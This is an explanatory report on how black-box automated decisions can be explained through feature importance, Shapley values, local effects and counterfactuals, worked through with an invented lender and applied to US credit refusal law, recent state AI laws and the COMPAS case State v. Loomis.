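# Types of explanation for black-box automated decisions: feature importance, local effects and counterfactuals

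## Three kinds of information about one decision

A black-box decision relies on a model whose workings are secret or too complex to follow, although anyone with access to the model can observe its output for any given input. Banks, insurers and courts use such models to turn facts about a person into a score. Each fact, such as income or a missed payment, is a factor, which machine-learning papers call a feature. When the score is used to make a yes-or-no decision, there is also a cut-off, the score at which a refusal becomes an approval.

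People have some reason to question automated decisions about them. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of 500,000 credit records in which 29 percent of consumers had scores at least fifty points apart across the three big US credit bureaus. The European Union's AI Act will entitle people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain high-risk decisions, though the start date has been postponed to 2 December 2027, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

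There is less agreement about what such an explanation should contain. An applicant who was refused a loan might learn which factors mattered and by how much, how one particular factor affected the decision, or what would have had to be different for the loan to be approved. Someone who needs one of these may get very little from the others.

### Explaining a decision without disclosing the model

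In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, Pedreschi and Giannotti (2018) write that a model may be a black box either because the people it affects cannot understand it or because its owner keeps it secret. Publishing the code would end the secrecy, but a model with thousands of interacting parts would be just as hard to understand.

In 2017, a working group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that explaining a decision does not require this kind of transparency. Its paper, *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017), defines an explanation as a description, in terms a person can interpret, of how a decision-maker took particular inputs and reached a particular conclusion. A record of the flow of bits through a computer would be about as useful for this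 as a record of the signals passing through a human loan officer's neurons, which nobody asks for.

Suppose the dispute is whether race played an improper part in a loan refusal. An investigator can run the same application through the model again with only the race changed. If the outcome changes, race played a part, and on Doshi-Velez and Kortz's account that is already a legally sufficient explanation, though the lender may want to find out for itself whether the training data or the algorithm was at fault. The investigator does not need to read the code, so the lender's trade secrets are safe.

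This kind of probing requires access to the model, which applicants rarely have. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes submitting inputs and viewing outputs as the weakest form of access to a trained model, and the least that any audit should have. The answers come from the system itself, so they are faithful to how it behaves. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more access. A refused applicant, though, wants to know about one outcome rather than the whole system that an audit covers.

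Guidotti and colleagues call a model globally interpretable when a person can follow its whole logic to every possible outcome, and locally interpretable when a person can understand only the reasons for a specific decision. Doshi-Velez and Kortz give an example from lending, where one person may be refused because of payment history and another because of insufficient income. A bank could therefore publish an accurate ranking of the factors that matter most across all its customers and still mislead an individual customer about why they were refused.

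Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models people can interpret instead of explaining black boxes, which is likely to perpetuate bad practice. This is a serious argument for a lender still choosing its model, but it is less useful to an applicant whom a lender has already refused. An interpretable model also doesn't settle what to tell that applicant. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, observe that a model can be explainable without its individual decisions being explainable.

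### Importance, local effect and counterfactual

Feature importance is a number or rank for how much each factor contributed to an output. In one of Fernández-Loría and colleagues' examples, the size of the loan accounts for a roughly 2.5 percent increase in one applicant's estimated probability of default. Such a contribution only makes sense relative to a baseline, which is a person or group used for comparison. The usual method is to replace the applicant's value for a factor with a standard value, such as the average, and see how much the output changes. When factors interact, the result depends on the order in which they are replaced. The most popular remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a factor's contribution over all the orders.

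A local effect is the change in the output for one person when one factor varies and the rest stay fixed. If *f* is the model, the effect of moving somebody's income from *a* to *b* is *f*(*b*, rest) − *f*(*a*, rest), where "rest" means that person's other factors at their actual values. Plotting the output against every possible income gives a curve, which *midr* (2025) calls a ceteris paribus curve, after the Latin for "other things being equal".

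Each person has their own curve, and Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting these curves individually because the average can hide differences between people. If increasing a factor raises half the scores and lowers the other half, the average curve may be flat. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) explains that parallel curves mean the factor has the same effect on every patient, while diverging or crossing curves mean its effect depends on the patient's other characteristics. If a model's curves for debt diverge or cross, the effect of debt has to be described for particular people.

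A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led the model to a different outcome. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank, whose loan application fails. The bank's counterfactual is that the application would have succeeded with a balance of $14,000. Software usually finds counterfactuals by searching for a small change that flips the result, and there is usually more than one. In an example from Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, a rejected job applicant called Kenji would have got the job either with one more year of experience or if he were white. Both statements are true of the model, but an employer would presumably rather send him the one about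 experience.

Local effects and counterfactuals are easy to confuse because both involve altering inputs. A local effect is the change in the output when one chosen factor is altered. A counterfactual starts from a chosen outcome and identifies the changes in factors that would produce it, which may include several changes made together. The two coincide only when a single change is enough to cross the cut-off.

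Importance scores differ even more from local effects and counterfactuals. Fernández-Loría and colleagues illustrate this with a toy system that has three yes-or-no factors, A, B and C. The score is A + B + 10AC + 10BC, and the system acts whenever the score is at least 1. When all three factors are present, the score is 22. Shapley values assign 10 points to C and 6 each to A and B, so C looks like the main factor. Yet C makes no difference to the decision. Without C the score is 2, which is still above the cut-off, and without A and B the score is zero with or without C.

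Computing the weights for the decision instead of the score gives A and B half each and C nothing, which seems right. However, a system that acts only if A and B are both present would get the same weights. Changing the decision requires removing both A and B under the original rule but only one of them under the new rule, so the weights alone do not show which rule a system uses. Fernández-Loría and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer counterfactuals for explaining decisions, while granting that weights were never meant for that purpose. *FLEX* (2025) points out that counterfactuals alone do not show which factors are most important.

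### The Harvard group's three questions

Doshi-Velez and Kortz arrived at their view of explanation by looking at what US law already demands of people. When it demands an explanation varies a great deal. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, for instance, while nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. What an explanation has to contain varies much less, and they boil it down to three questions, at least one of which any explanation should answer:

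- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or vice versa?

Feature importance answers the question about main factors, and Doshi-Velez and Kortz say the factors should ideally be listed in order of significance. This is useful when a decision-maker must consider some factors, such as a child's interests in a custody case, or ignore others. A factor's local effect, compared with the cut-off, shows whether changing that factor would have changed the decision. They think this is most useful where information has both proper and improper uses, such as race in college admissions.

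The question about similar cases is closest to a counterfactual. If a neighbour with similar finances got the loan, the neighbour's file is a set of changed inputs that produced a different outcome, and the remaining task is to find which of the differences caused it. The fit is loose, because a counterfactual that alters a single factor also answers the question about changing a factor, and because when two very different people get the same result, the question is why some factor had no effect.

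Courts have their own version of the local effect, the "but-for" test of causation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 job discrimination case, the US Supreme Court explained that the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in the National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock*). McNicholas (2020) points out that US employment law also has a more lenient standard, which requires only that a protected trait was a "motivating factor". So in law, as in Fernández-Loría and colleagues' arithmetic, a factor that a decision-maker used may not have decided the outcome.

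Changing one factor at a time can miss the effect of several factors combined. Huang and Grote describe a hiring model that denies a candidate an interview. She would still have been denied it had she been white or had she been a man, but would have got it as a white man. Testing race and sex separately would therefore make the model appear not to discriminate. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) considers how to assign responsibility when factors are decisive only as a set. One can hold the set responsible but none of its members, or divide responsibility equally among them regardless of context, and neither option is satisfying.

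Doshi-Velez and Kortz set two technical conditions for a machine to answer the three questions. The first, local explanation, requires a way to vary the inputs around a particular case and find which of them change the outcome most. The second, counterfactual faithfulness, requires the explanation to hold as a causal claim. A person who is told that they were denied a loan because of their income, and whose income then rises, may reasonably expect to get the loan. The explanation only has to hold in related situations. An explanation about a frail elderly patient should still hold for a similar patient who is a little less frail, but it need not hold for a young patient with cancer.

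Both conditions can be measured. Doshi-Velez and Kortz treat the explanation as a separate system, a simple rule that takes the same inputs as the model and makes its own prediction. One can then change the inputs slightly and count how often the rule and the model agree. A regulator could require agreement in some proportion of cases, or in certain contexts, without limiting the model's complexity elsewhere.

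They were optimistic that agreement would be common, because developers already train models to have fairly simple boundaries between the two outcomes. Günther and colleagues are less sure. They show an example from a random forest, a common type of model that combines many decision trees, in which raising a person's working hours to the suggested level flips the result but raising them further flips it back. The counterfactual was correct, but anyone who took it to mean "at least this many hours" would have been wrong. The recipient also can't tell from the explanation alone which type of model the bank has. Günther and colleagues want providers to state the range over which each explanation holds, which seems a minimal requirement.

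### What has to exist before anyone asks

Even a well-behaved model can be explained only in terms that its designers prepared for. A camera-based security system takes in pixels, for example, but a court may want to know about gender. Doshi-Velez and Kortz note that testing for the effect of gender would require an alternative face that differed only in gender. They see relatively few difficulties where a law or regulation lists the relevant terms in advance, since designers can then train the system to map its inputs onto them. In litigation, however, the relevant terms tend to emerge during the case, and a model's explanation, unlike a witness's, cannot be refined afterwards without more data.

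A model that isn't given a sensitive factor may still pick it up from a proxy, a factor that carries information about another factor. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London in the 1970s and 1980s. It had no field for ethnicity, but it inferred ethnicity from surnames and places of birth and marked applicants down accordingly. Doshi-Velez and Kortz conclude that somebody has to collect data on a protected trait to check that a model is not using it. For example, no one can find the proxies for age in a data set that doesn't record age. Doshi-Velez and Kortz would allow such data to be collected but restrict its use to testing.

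The other requirement is that someone store the model's inputs. A doctor who gave no reasons at the time can usually supply some when sued, though people's accounts of their own decisions are often inaccurate. A model is not subject to embarrassment or social pressure and will reproduce its decision exactly if the inputs were kept, but many systems discard them to save space or protect privacy. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Designing Artificial Intelligence to Explain Itself*, Kortz said that designers would have to intentionally build in the capacity to explain. Where they did not, courts have some remedies from older disputes over missing records, such as drawing inferences against the party that should have had them.

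Doshi-Velez and Kortz concluded that, for now, AI systems should meet the standard of explanation that the law already sets for people. They conceded that there was little data on what this would cost.

### A lender small enough to check by hand

An invented lender serves as the running example. Its score starts at 700. It takes off 100 points if the applicant missed a payment in the past year or has a high debt ratio, and it does so only once, even if both are true, as a lender might if it took them for two signs of the same trouble. It takes off another 40 for a short credit history. The cut-off is 650. Three yes-or-no factors make eight possible applicants:

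| Missed payment | High debt ratio | Short history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 700 | Approve |
| No | No | Yes | 660 | Approve |
| Yes | No | No | 600 | Refuse |
| No | Yes | No | 600 | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | No | 600 | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Yes | 560 | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Yes | 560 | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 560 | Refuse |

The applicant in the last row has all three problems, scores 560 and is refused. The lender is a black box to this applicant, but the example is useful because the reader can see the whole rule, which fits in three sentences. Feature importance, local effects and counterfactuals will give the applicant different answers about the refusal, and all of them will be correct. The answers differ because the rule contains the word "or", not because any of it is secret.

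The answer an applicant should get depends on what they plan to do with it. Huang and Grote distinguish contesting a past decision from recourse, which is a change a person can make to get a better decision next time. A single counterfactual will seldom serve both purposes. One that changes a trait the lender is not allowed to consider, such as race or age, could help the applicant contest the decision, but people cannot change most of these traits at will.

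Huang and Grote doubt that counterfactuals are much use for finding errors in the data. They imagine Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. If the bank tells her the ratio at which she would have qualified, she can see that hers is already lower and that something is wrong, but she won't discover the error if the bank mentions some other factor instead. Showing her the record would be simpler and would always reveal the error.

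The pairings below are a hypothesis, for the laws, judgments and experiments that follow to test.

| Legal question | Information it seems to call for |
|---|---|
| Was a forbidden factor used? | Feature importance, covering likely proxies as well |
| Was it decisive? | The factor's local effect, read against the cut-off |
| Is the data wrong? | The stored record, with feature importance as a guide to which entries to check |
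| What can I change? | A counterfactual explanation, limited to things the person can alter |

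## Credit refusals in the United States: naming the principal reasons

American lenders had to explain their refusals long before any of them used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids them to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, marital status or age, and amendments that Congress passed in 1976 also require them to give reasons to the people they turn down. Under Regulation B, federal rules that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, the reasons must be specific and must include the principal ones. A lender therefore has to work out which factors counted most against a particular person, and is in effect reporting feature importance.

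The duty extends beyond new loans to any "adverse action", such as closing an account, worsening its terms or refusing to raise a credit limit. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. It can state its reasons in the notice. Alternatively, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, it can tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them.

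According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), Congress required lenders to explain credit refusals both to discourage discrimination and to help applicants. Applicants who know the reasons can try to improve their credit, or correct the record if the lender relied on a mistake.

### What a refusal notice must contain

Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Each reason must accurately describe a factor that the lender actually considered or scored. Lenders must do more than tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.

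A lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks strange. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender must list it in the notice, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can list "length of residence" without specifying whether the applicant had lived there too long or too briefly.

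When a lender combines a score with a human assessment, the reasons must come from whichever part the applicant failed. If the score was inconclusive and a loan officer made the final decision, the reasons must come from both. Some systems refuse applicants automatically because of a particular fact, such as a bankruptcy, and the lender must then disclose that fact.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires anyone who uses a credit score from a credit bureau in making an adverse decision, including landlords, insurers and employers, to disclose the score and its "key factors". The Act defines these as the factors that hurt the particular person's score, listed "in the order of their importance", which is close to a textbook definition of feature importance. The list is generally limited to four factors, with a fifth allowed if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries.

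A lender cannot satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act by copying these key factors, because they explain only the bureau's score. The principal reasons must explain the lender's decision, which may also have depended on income or the lender's own records.

### The CFPB's circulars on complex models

By 2022 some lenders were using models so complex that the lenders could not accurately identify the reasons for a refusal. In its circular that year, the CFPB concluded that these lenders still had to give specific reasons. The duty applies whatever technology a lender uses, and failing to understand its own model is no defence. A lender that can't give accurate reasons therefore can't lawfully use the model to refuse credit.

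In a footnote, the CFPB wrote that software that explains a model's outputs after the fact gives explanations that approximate the model. It said lenders must be able to check the accuracy of these approximations, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that lenders could not simply tick the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in the agency's sample forms. If a model refused someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender treated profession as a guide to future income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission had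 accused the card company CompuCredit of cutting credit limits for customers who used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the acting director, Russell Vought, wrote that the agency would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the compliance burden. He added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but the CFPB's web page for the 2023 circular now contains only a note that the content has been archived.

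The withdrawal removed no legal obligations, because the circulars were statements of policy and created none of their own. Most of their argument consisted of quotations from the Act, Regulation B and the commentary, which all still apply and do not exempt complex models. Lenders have lost the worked examples and the explicit warning about checking approximations.

Enforcement has probably changed more. The CFPB said it would give low priority to pursuing companies that did not follow the withdrawn guidance and would limit its own enforcement to what statutes require. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can still bring cases.

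The CFPB has since amended Regulation B through an April 2026 rule that took effect on 21 July. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists the main changes, which concern discriminatory effects, lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and statements that discourage applicants, but not the duty to give reasons.

One of the changes, the removal of the "effects test", does affect what an applicant can do with the reasons. For decades, this test in Regulation B meant that a lending practice could be illegal if it harmed a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the lender intended. For example, a notice might name a postcode that is a proxy for ethnicity. Before July the applicant could have relied on the effect alone, but under the amended rules she would have to show that the lender meant to discriminate.

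The amendments may not last. Fair-housing and community groups and two companies sued in Washington in May 2026 to overturn them, but did not ask the court to suspend them in the meantime. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027, and the loser will probably appeal. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

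### Reasons from a points scorecard

The commentary's methods for selecting reasons are easiest to follow on a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with a group's average and gives the factors with the largest shortfalls as the reasons. The group can be all applicants, or only those whose total was at or slightly above the cut-off. Lenders may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

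A lender can lawfully give different main reasons for refusing the same applicant, depending on whether it compares her points with the average for all applicants or for those who barely passed. Suppose a scorecard awards up to 100 points for payment record and up to 40 for length of credit history, and she gets 60 for payments and none for history. If all applicants average 80 and 30, her shortfalls are 20 and 30, so history is the main reason. If applicants who barely passed average 75 and 10, her shortfalls are 15 and 10, so payment record is the main reason.

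Both comparisons are sensible. Comparing her with everyone shows where she is unusually weak, but comparing her with people who barely passed is likely to be more useful to someone who wants to pass next time, because it shows where she falls short of what was good enough.

The arithmetic is simple because each factor has its own points. In the invented lender's rule, a missed payment and a high debt ratio share a single deduction of 100 points, so neither has a shortfall of its own. Machine-learning models contain many such interactions, and lenders who use them need a way to divide the points among the factors.

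### Dividing a shared deduction with Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953 to a problem in game theory, that of dividing a group's winnings among players who contributed jointly. To apply it to a score, let *v*(*S*) be the score when the factors in a set *S* have the applicant's values and all the others have baseline values. If there are *n* factors, the Shapley value of factor *i* is

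φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of factors in the set. The right-hand bracket is the change in the score when factor *i* joins the set. The left-hand bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*.

The refused applicant has all three problems and scores 560. The baseline is a person with none of them, who scores 700. The missed payment lowers the score by 100 if it is added before the high debt, but not if it is added after, because the lender has already deducted those points. Each happens in half the orders, so the missed payment's Shapley value is −50. The same reasoning gives −50 for the high debt. Short history lowers the score by 40 in every order, so its value is −40.

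Shapley proved that no other formula has all of the following properties, usually called axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The contributions add up to the whole gap between the applicant and the baseline, here −50 − 50 − 40 = −140.
- **Symmetry.** Factors that always make the same difference get the same value, as the missed payment and the high debt do.
- **Null factor.** A factor that never changes the score gets zero.
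- **Additivity.** If a score is the sum of two parts, each factor's value is the sum of its values for the parts.

These properties make the division orderly, but it does not describe anything that happened to the applicant. Under this rule, a missed payment lowers a score by either 100 points or nothing, and the 50 points assigned to it are a fair share of the total loss.

An additive scorecard has no interaction effects to divide among factors, so a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points on that factor minus the baseline's. Averaging this value over a comparison group gives the negative of the commentary's shortfall. Shapley values can therefore extend both of the commentary's comparisons to models with interactions, although the commentary does not mention Shapley values.

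The choice of baseline matters at least as much as it did on the scorecard. At the invented lender, the only people who barely pass are those with a short history and no other problem, who score 660. Compared with them, the applicant's short history contributes nothing, because they have one too, so it drops off the list. Comparing the applicant with everyone requires knowing how common each kind of person is. If the eight kinds in the lender's table are equally common, the average score is 605, and averaging the applicant's Shapley values over all eight baselines gives the last row below.

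| Baseline | Missed payment | High debt ratio | Short history | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-free person (700) | −50 | −50 | −40 | −140 |
| Person who barely passed (660) | −50 | −50 | 0 | −100 |
| All eight kinds of applicant (average 605) | −12.5 | −12.5 | −20 | −45 |

Short history, which disappeared in the comparison with people who barely passed, is now the main reason. Three-quarters of this population have missed a payment or have high debts, so the applicant's own problems of this kind hardly stand out. If only a fifth of applicants had either of those problems and a fifth had a short history, the values would be −40, −40 and −32, and short history would be last again. The ranking changes only because the applicant is compared with different people, since the lender's rule and the applicant's file stay the same.

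The comparison with all applicants gives a poor answer here, because short history had no bearing on the refusal, alone or in any combination. With either the missed payment or the high debt on file, the applicant fails whatever the length of the history. With neither, the applicant passes with 660 despite the short history. Calculating Shapley values for the decision instead of the score removes the irrelevant factor, as it does in Fernández-Loría and colleagues' toy system, so short history gets zero even against the problem-free baseline.

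The two federal statutes differ in the same way. Short history counts under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which concerns effects on a score, because it lowered the score by 40 points. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act concerns reasons for an action, and on that reading short history should not be listed. The commentary nevertheless lets lenders choose reasons by comparing points, presumably because the answers seldom differ so much on an ordinary scorecard.

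### Why the software approximates

An exact calculation for the invented lender requires only eight scores, one for each set of factors. Each additional factor doubles the number of sets, so there are about a million sets with 20 factors and about a quadrillion with 50. If the baseline is a group of people, the software has to evaluate each set for every person in the group.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used family of shortcuts for calculating Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, the version that works on any model, tries a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear formula to the resulting scores. The formula's coefficients would be exactly the Shapley values if every set were included. Because a sample gives only estimates, two runs may put closely matched factors in a different order, which is a problem when only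 four can go on the notice.

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published the following year, is for models made of decision trees, a common type in lending. Because of additivity, it can calculate each tree's values separately and add them. Within a tree, it tracks all the sets at once as it moves down the branches, so the work no longer doubles with each factor. The results are exact for the chosen way of filling in missing factors, but the software offers more than one. It can take the missing values from a comparison group or weight each branch by the share of training cases that went down it. Two lenders using TreeSHAP on identical models may therefore give different reasons.

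### Filling in absent factors

To calculate *v*(*S*), the software needs values for the factors outside *S*. It can draw them from anyone in the comparison group, which treats those factors as independent of the factors in *S*. Or it can account for correlations by drawing them only from people who resemble the applicant on the factors in *S*.

Suppose the invented lender also records whether applicants are under 25 but does not use this in the score. Half of all applicants are under 25. All of them have a short history, and nobody else does. An applicant under 25 loses 40 points for short history, so the average deduction across all applicants is 20. The independent method attributes the whole difference of −20 to short history and nothing to age. The method that respects correlations attributes −10 to each, even though the score does not use age, because knowing only that someone is under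 25 is enough to predict the deduction.

The commentary nearly settles which version a refusal notice should use, because the reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored. A notice that named age here would be false. The correlated version could still help an investigator looking for proxies, because it shows that the score carries information about age.

The independent method also has a weakness, because it can create unrealistic applicants. Combining one applicant's number of credit cards with another's total credit limit may produce an applicant with no cards and a $30,000 limit. The training data contained no such applicant, so the model's score may be close to arbitrary, but the method still includes it in the average.

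In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued that the right choice of method depends on the purpose. In a test on loans from the online lender LendingClub, they replaced the values of each method's top-ranked factors with averages. Changing the factors ranked highest by the independent method reduced the predicted risk of default more. This supports using that method to explain what a lender's model does, though the test used a simple linear model, where invented people do the least harm.

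### Testing explanation tools on lending models

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), the non-profit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested whether explanation tools give lenders accurate reasons. They built models that predict default from credit bureau data. The models ranged from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to boosted trees and neural networks. The researchers applied tools from seven companies and open-source methods including SHAP. In one test of faithfulness, they changed the factors that a tool had named for a refused applicant and measured how far the model's estimate of risk moved.

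Some of the tools reliably found factors that mattered to the refusals, even on complex models. No tool was best on every test, and tools that did well could still name different factors for the same person, a problem covered in a later section. These results are better than one might have expected from the CFPB's footnote, but a lender still cannot assume that any given tool will work on its own model.

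A test that changes factors must change them together as well as one at a time. For the invented lender's applicant, removing either the missed payment or the high debt alone leaves the score at 560, so a tool that named both would look wrong if the test changed only one factor at a time.

### What a list of reasons leaves open

A list of reasons reveals little about whether any of them was decisive. For the same applicant, a notice naming a missed payment, a high debt ratio and a short credit history would be accurate. Dealing with the missed payment would achieve nothing, though the applicant might reasonably suppose it would help. The notice also does not have to mention that the cut-off is 650 or that two of the problems share a deduction.

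Automatic refusals are a partial exception. If a bankruptcy alone is enough for the lender to refuse an application, the lender must name it, so the applicant learns of a factor that was sufficient for the refusal. The application might still have failed on its score without the bankruptcy.

A list is more useful for finding errors. Someone who has never missed a payment and reads "missed payment" on a notice knows which entry to dispute. Correcting the entry may not change the outcome, since an applicant who does have high debts will be refused anyway, but the lender will be deciding on the right facts. A list can also expose an improper factor if the lender reports it honestly, though naming a factor does not make it lawful to use. Later experiments examine whether applicants can act on the reasons they receive.

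### Quebec, California and Colorado

Other North American laws cover more than credit decisions but differ in how much they require decision-makers to disclose about individual factors. Quebec's Law 25 is the closest to the American credit rules. Since 22 September 2023, a business has had to tell people when it makes a decision about them exclusively by automated means. If they ask, it must also tell them what personal information it used and the reasons, principal factors and parameters that led to the decision. The rule does not apply if even one human has a real say in the outcome.

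California's regulations take effect on 1 January 2027 and are also limited to systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a human reviewer takes a system outside the rules only if they understand its output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. People covered by the rules can ask what the system was for, how it processed their information to produce its output, and how the business used that output. This right does not expressly include a ranking of factors.

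Colorado's law starts on the same date and applies more widely, covering any system whose output "materially influences" an important decision. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2026 to replace a broader 2024 law that never took effect. A legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

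Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a person who gets an adverse decision must receive, within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the system's role in it. They can then ask for the types and sources of personal data involved, correct factual errors and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. The statute mentions "principal factors" only in describing what this human reviewer must be able to understand, and does not give the consumer a right to see them.

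The legislature left the content of the notices to the Colorado Attorney General (2026), whose August draft rules went much further. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the draft would require notices to state the principal reasons specifically. Another firm, Fisher Phillips, warned employers that they would be unable to use a hiring tool if its vendor could not supply the principal reasons for individual results. The CFPB took nearly the same position on credit in 2022 but has since withdrawn it.

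Colorado's Department of Law has adopted its rules, which also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2 December 2026). Lenders can use their federal refusal notice to meet the state's notice requirements only if it contains everything Colorado requires. A bare list of four reasons would not be enough, because it would omit the system's role and the applicant's right to seek human review.

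## The COMPAS risk score: did race, sex or age affect the result?

A loan refusal notice lists the factors that counted most against the borrower. A defendant who thinks a court treated him more harshly because he is a man, or because he is Black, needs to know only that factor's local effect, meaning how it changed the result.

This dispute has centred in American criminal courts on COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which scores people from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Northpointe, now called equivant, developed it to help prison and probation staff plan supervision and treatment, but judges began to see the scores at sentencing too. The company treats the weights behind the scores as a trade secret.

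### Sex and secrecy in State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision in ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years under supervision.

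Loomis appealed, arguing in part that COMPAS took his sex into account. Nobody in court knew exactly how it did so. He said the software treated being male as a risk factor. The State said COMPAS scored men and women the same way, then ranked each person against others of the same sex.

These accounts could imply opposite effects of sex on the score. If being male adds points, Loomis would have scored lower as a woman. But if he was ranked against other men, and men's raw scores tend to be higher, a woman with identical answers would have ranked higher among women and so got a higher score. The opinion doesn't mention anyone running his file again with only the sex changed, which would have shown which account was true without disclosing the formula.

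In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence without settling how COMPAS used sex. It held that including sex made the score more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex. Loomis had argued only that he was denied due process, not equal protection, so the court did not consider whether an accurate generalisation about men might still be unconstitutional. In 1976 the US Supreme Court had struck down an Oklahoma law that set a higher beer-buying age for men, despite statistics about young men's drinking.

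On secrecy, the justices said that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as the entry recording 12 arrests, and dispute the resulting scores. He could not find out how much any one answer had contributed. Even someone who finds a mistake may need to know this. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) describes Glenn Rodríguez, who was refused parole and then noticed an error on his COMPAS form. He could not get the decision changed because he did not know the error's local effect and so could not show that it had affected his score.

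The ruling allows Wisconsin judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The scores also cannot be the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence, and reports containing the scores must carry written warnings, including one about the secret weights.

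The justices accepted the trial judge's statement that Loomis's sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. This amounts to a but-for test of the score that relies only on the judge's own account. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but complained that the lawyers could answer few questions about how COMPAS worked. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court had refused it.

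### From one person's effect to an average

With access to a model, measuring a local effect takes little work. An investigator varies one factor and records the scores, which form what Goldstein and colleagues called an individual conditional expectation curve. A yes-or-no factor has only two values, so the invented lender's "curves" for a missed payment fit in a table:

| Other factors | Score without missed payment | Score with missed payment | Effect |
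|---|---|---|---|
| No high debt, long history | 700 | 600 | −100 |
| No high debt, short history | 660 | 560 | −100 |
| High debt, long history | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| High debt, short history (the refused applicant) | 560 | 560 | 0 |
| Average | 630 | 580 | −50 |

The missed payment did nothing to this applicant's score, though it would have cost someone without high debt 100 points. The last row is the partial dependence, a measure that the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. For *N* people, it is

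PD(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*, restᵢ)

where restᵢ stands for person *i*'s other factors. The average effect of −50 assumes that the four combinations are equally common, and it is not the effect on any actual applicant. If nine in ten people had high debts, it would be −10.

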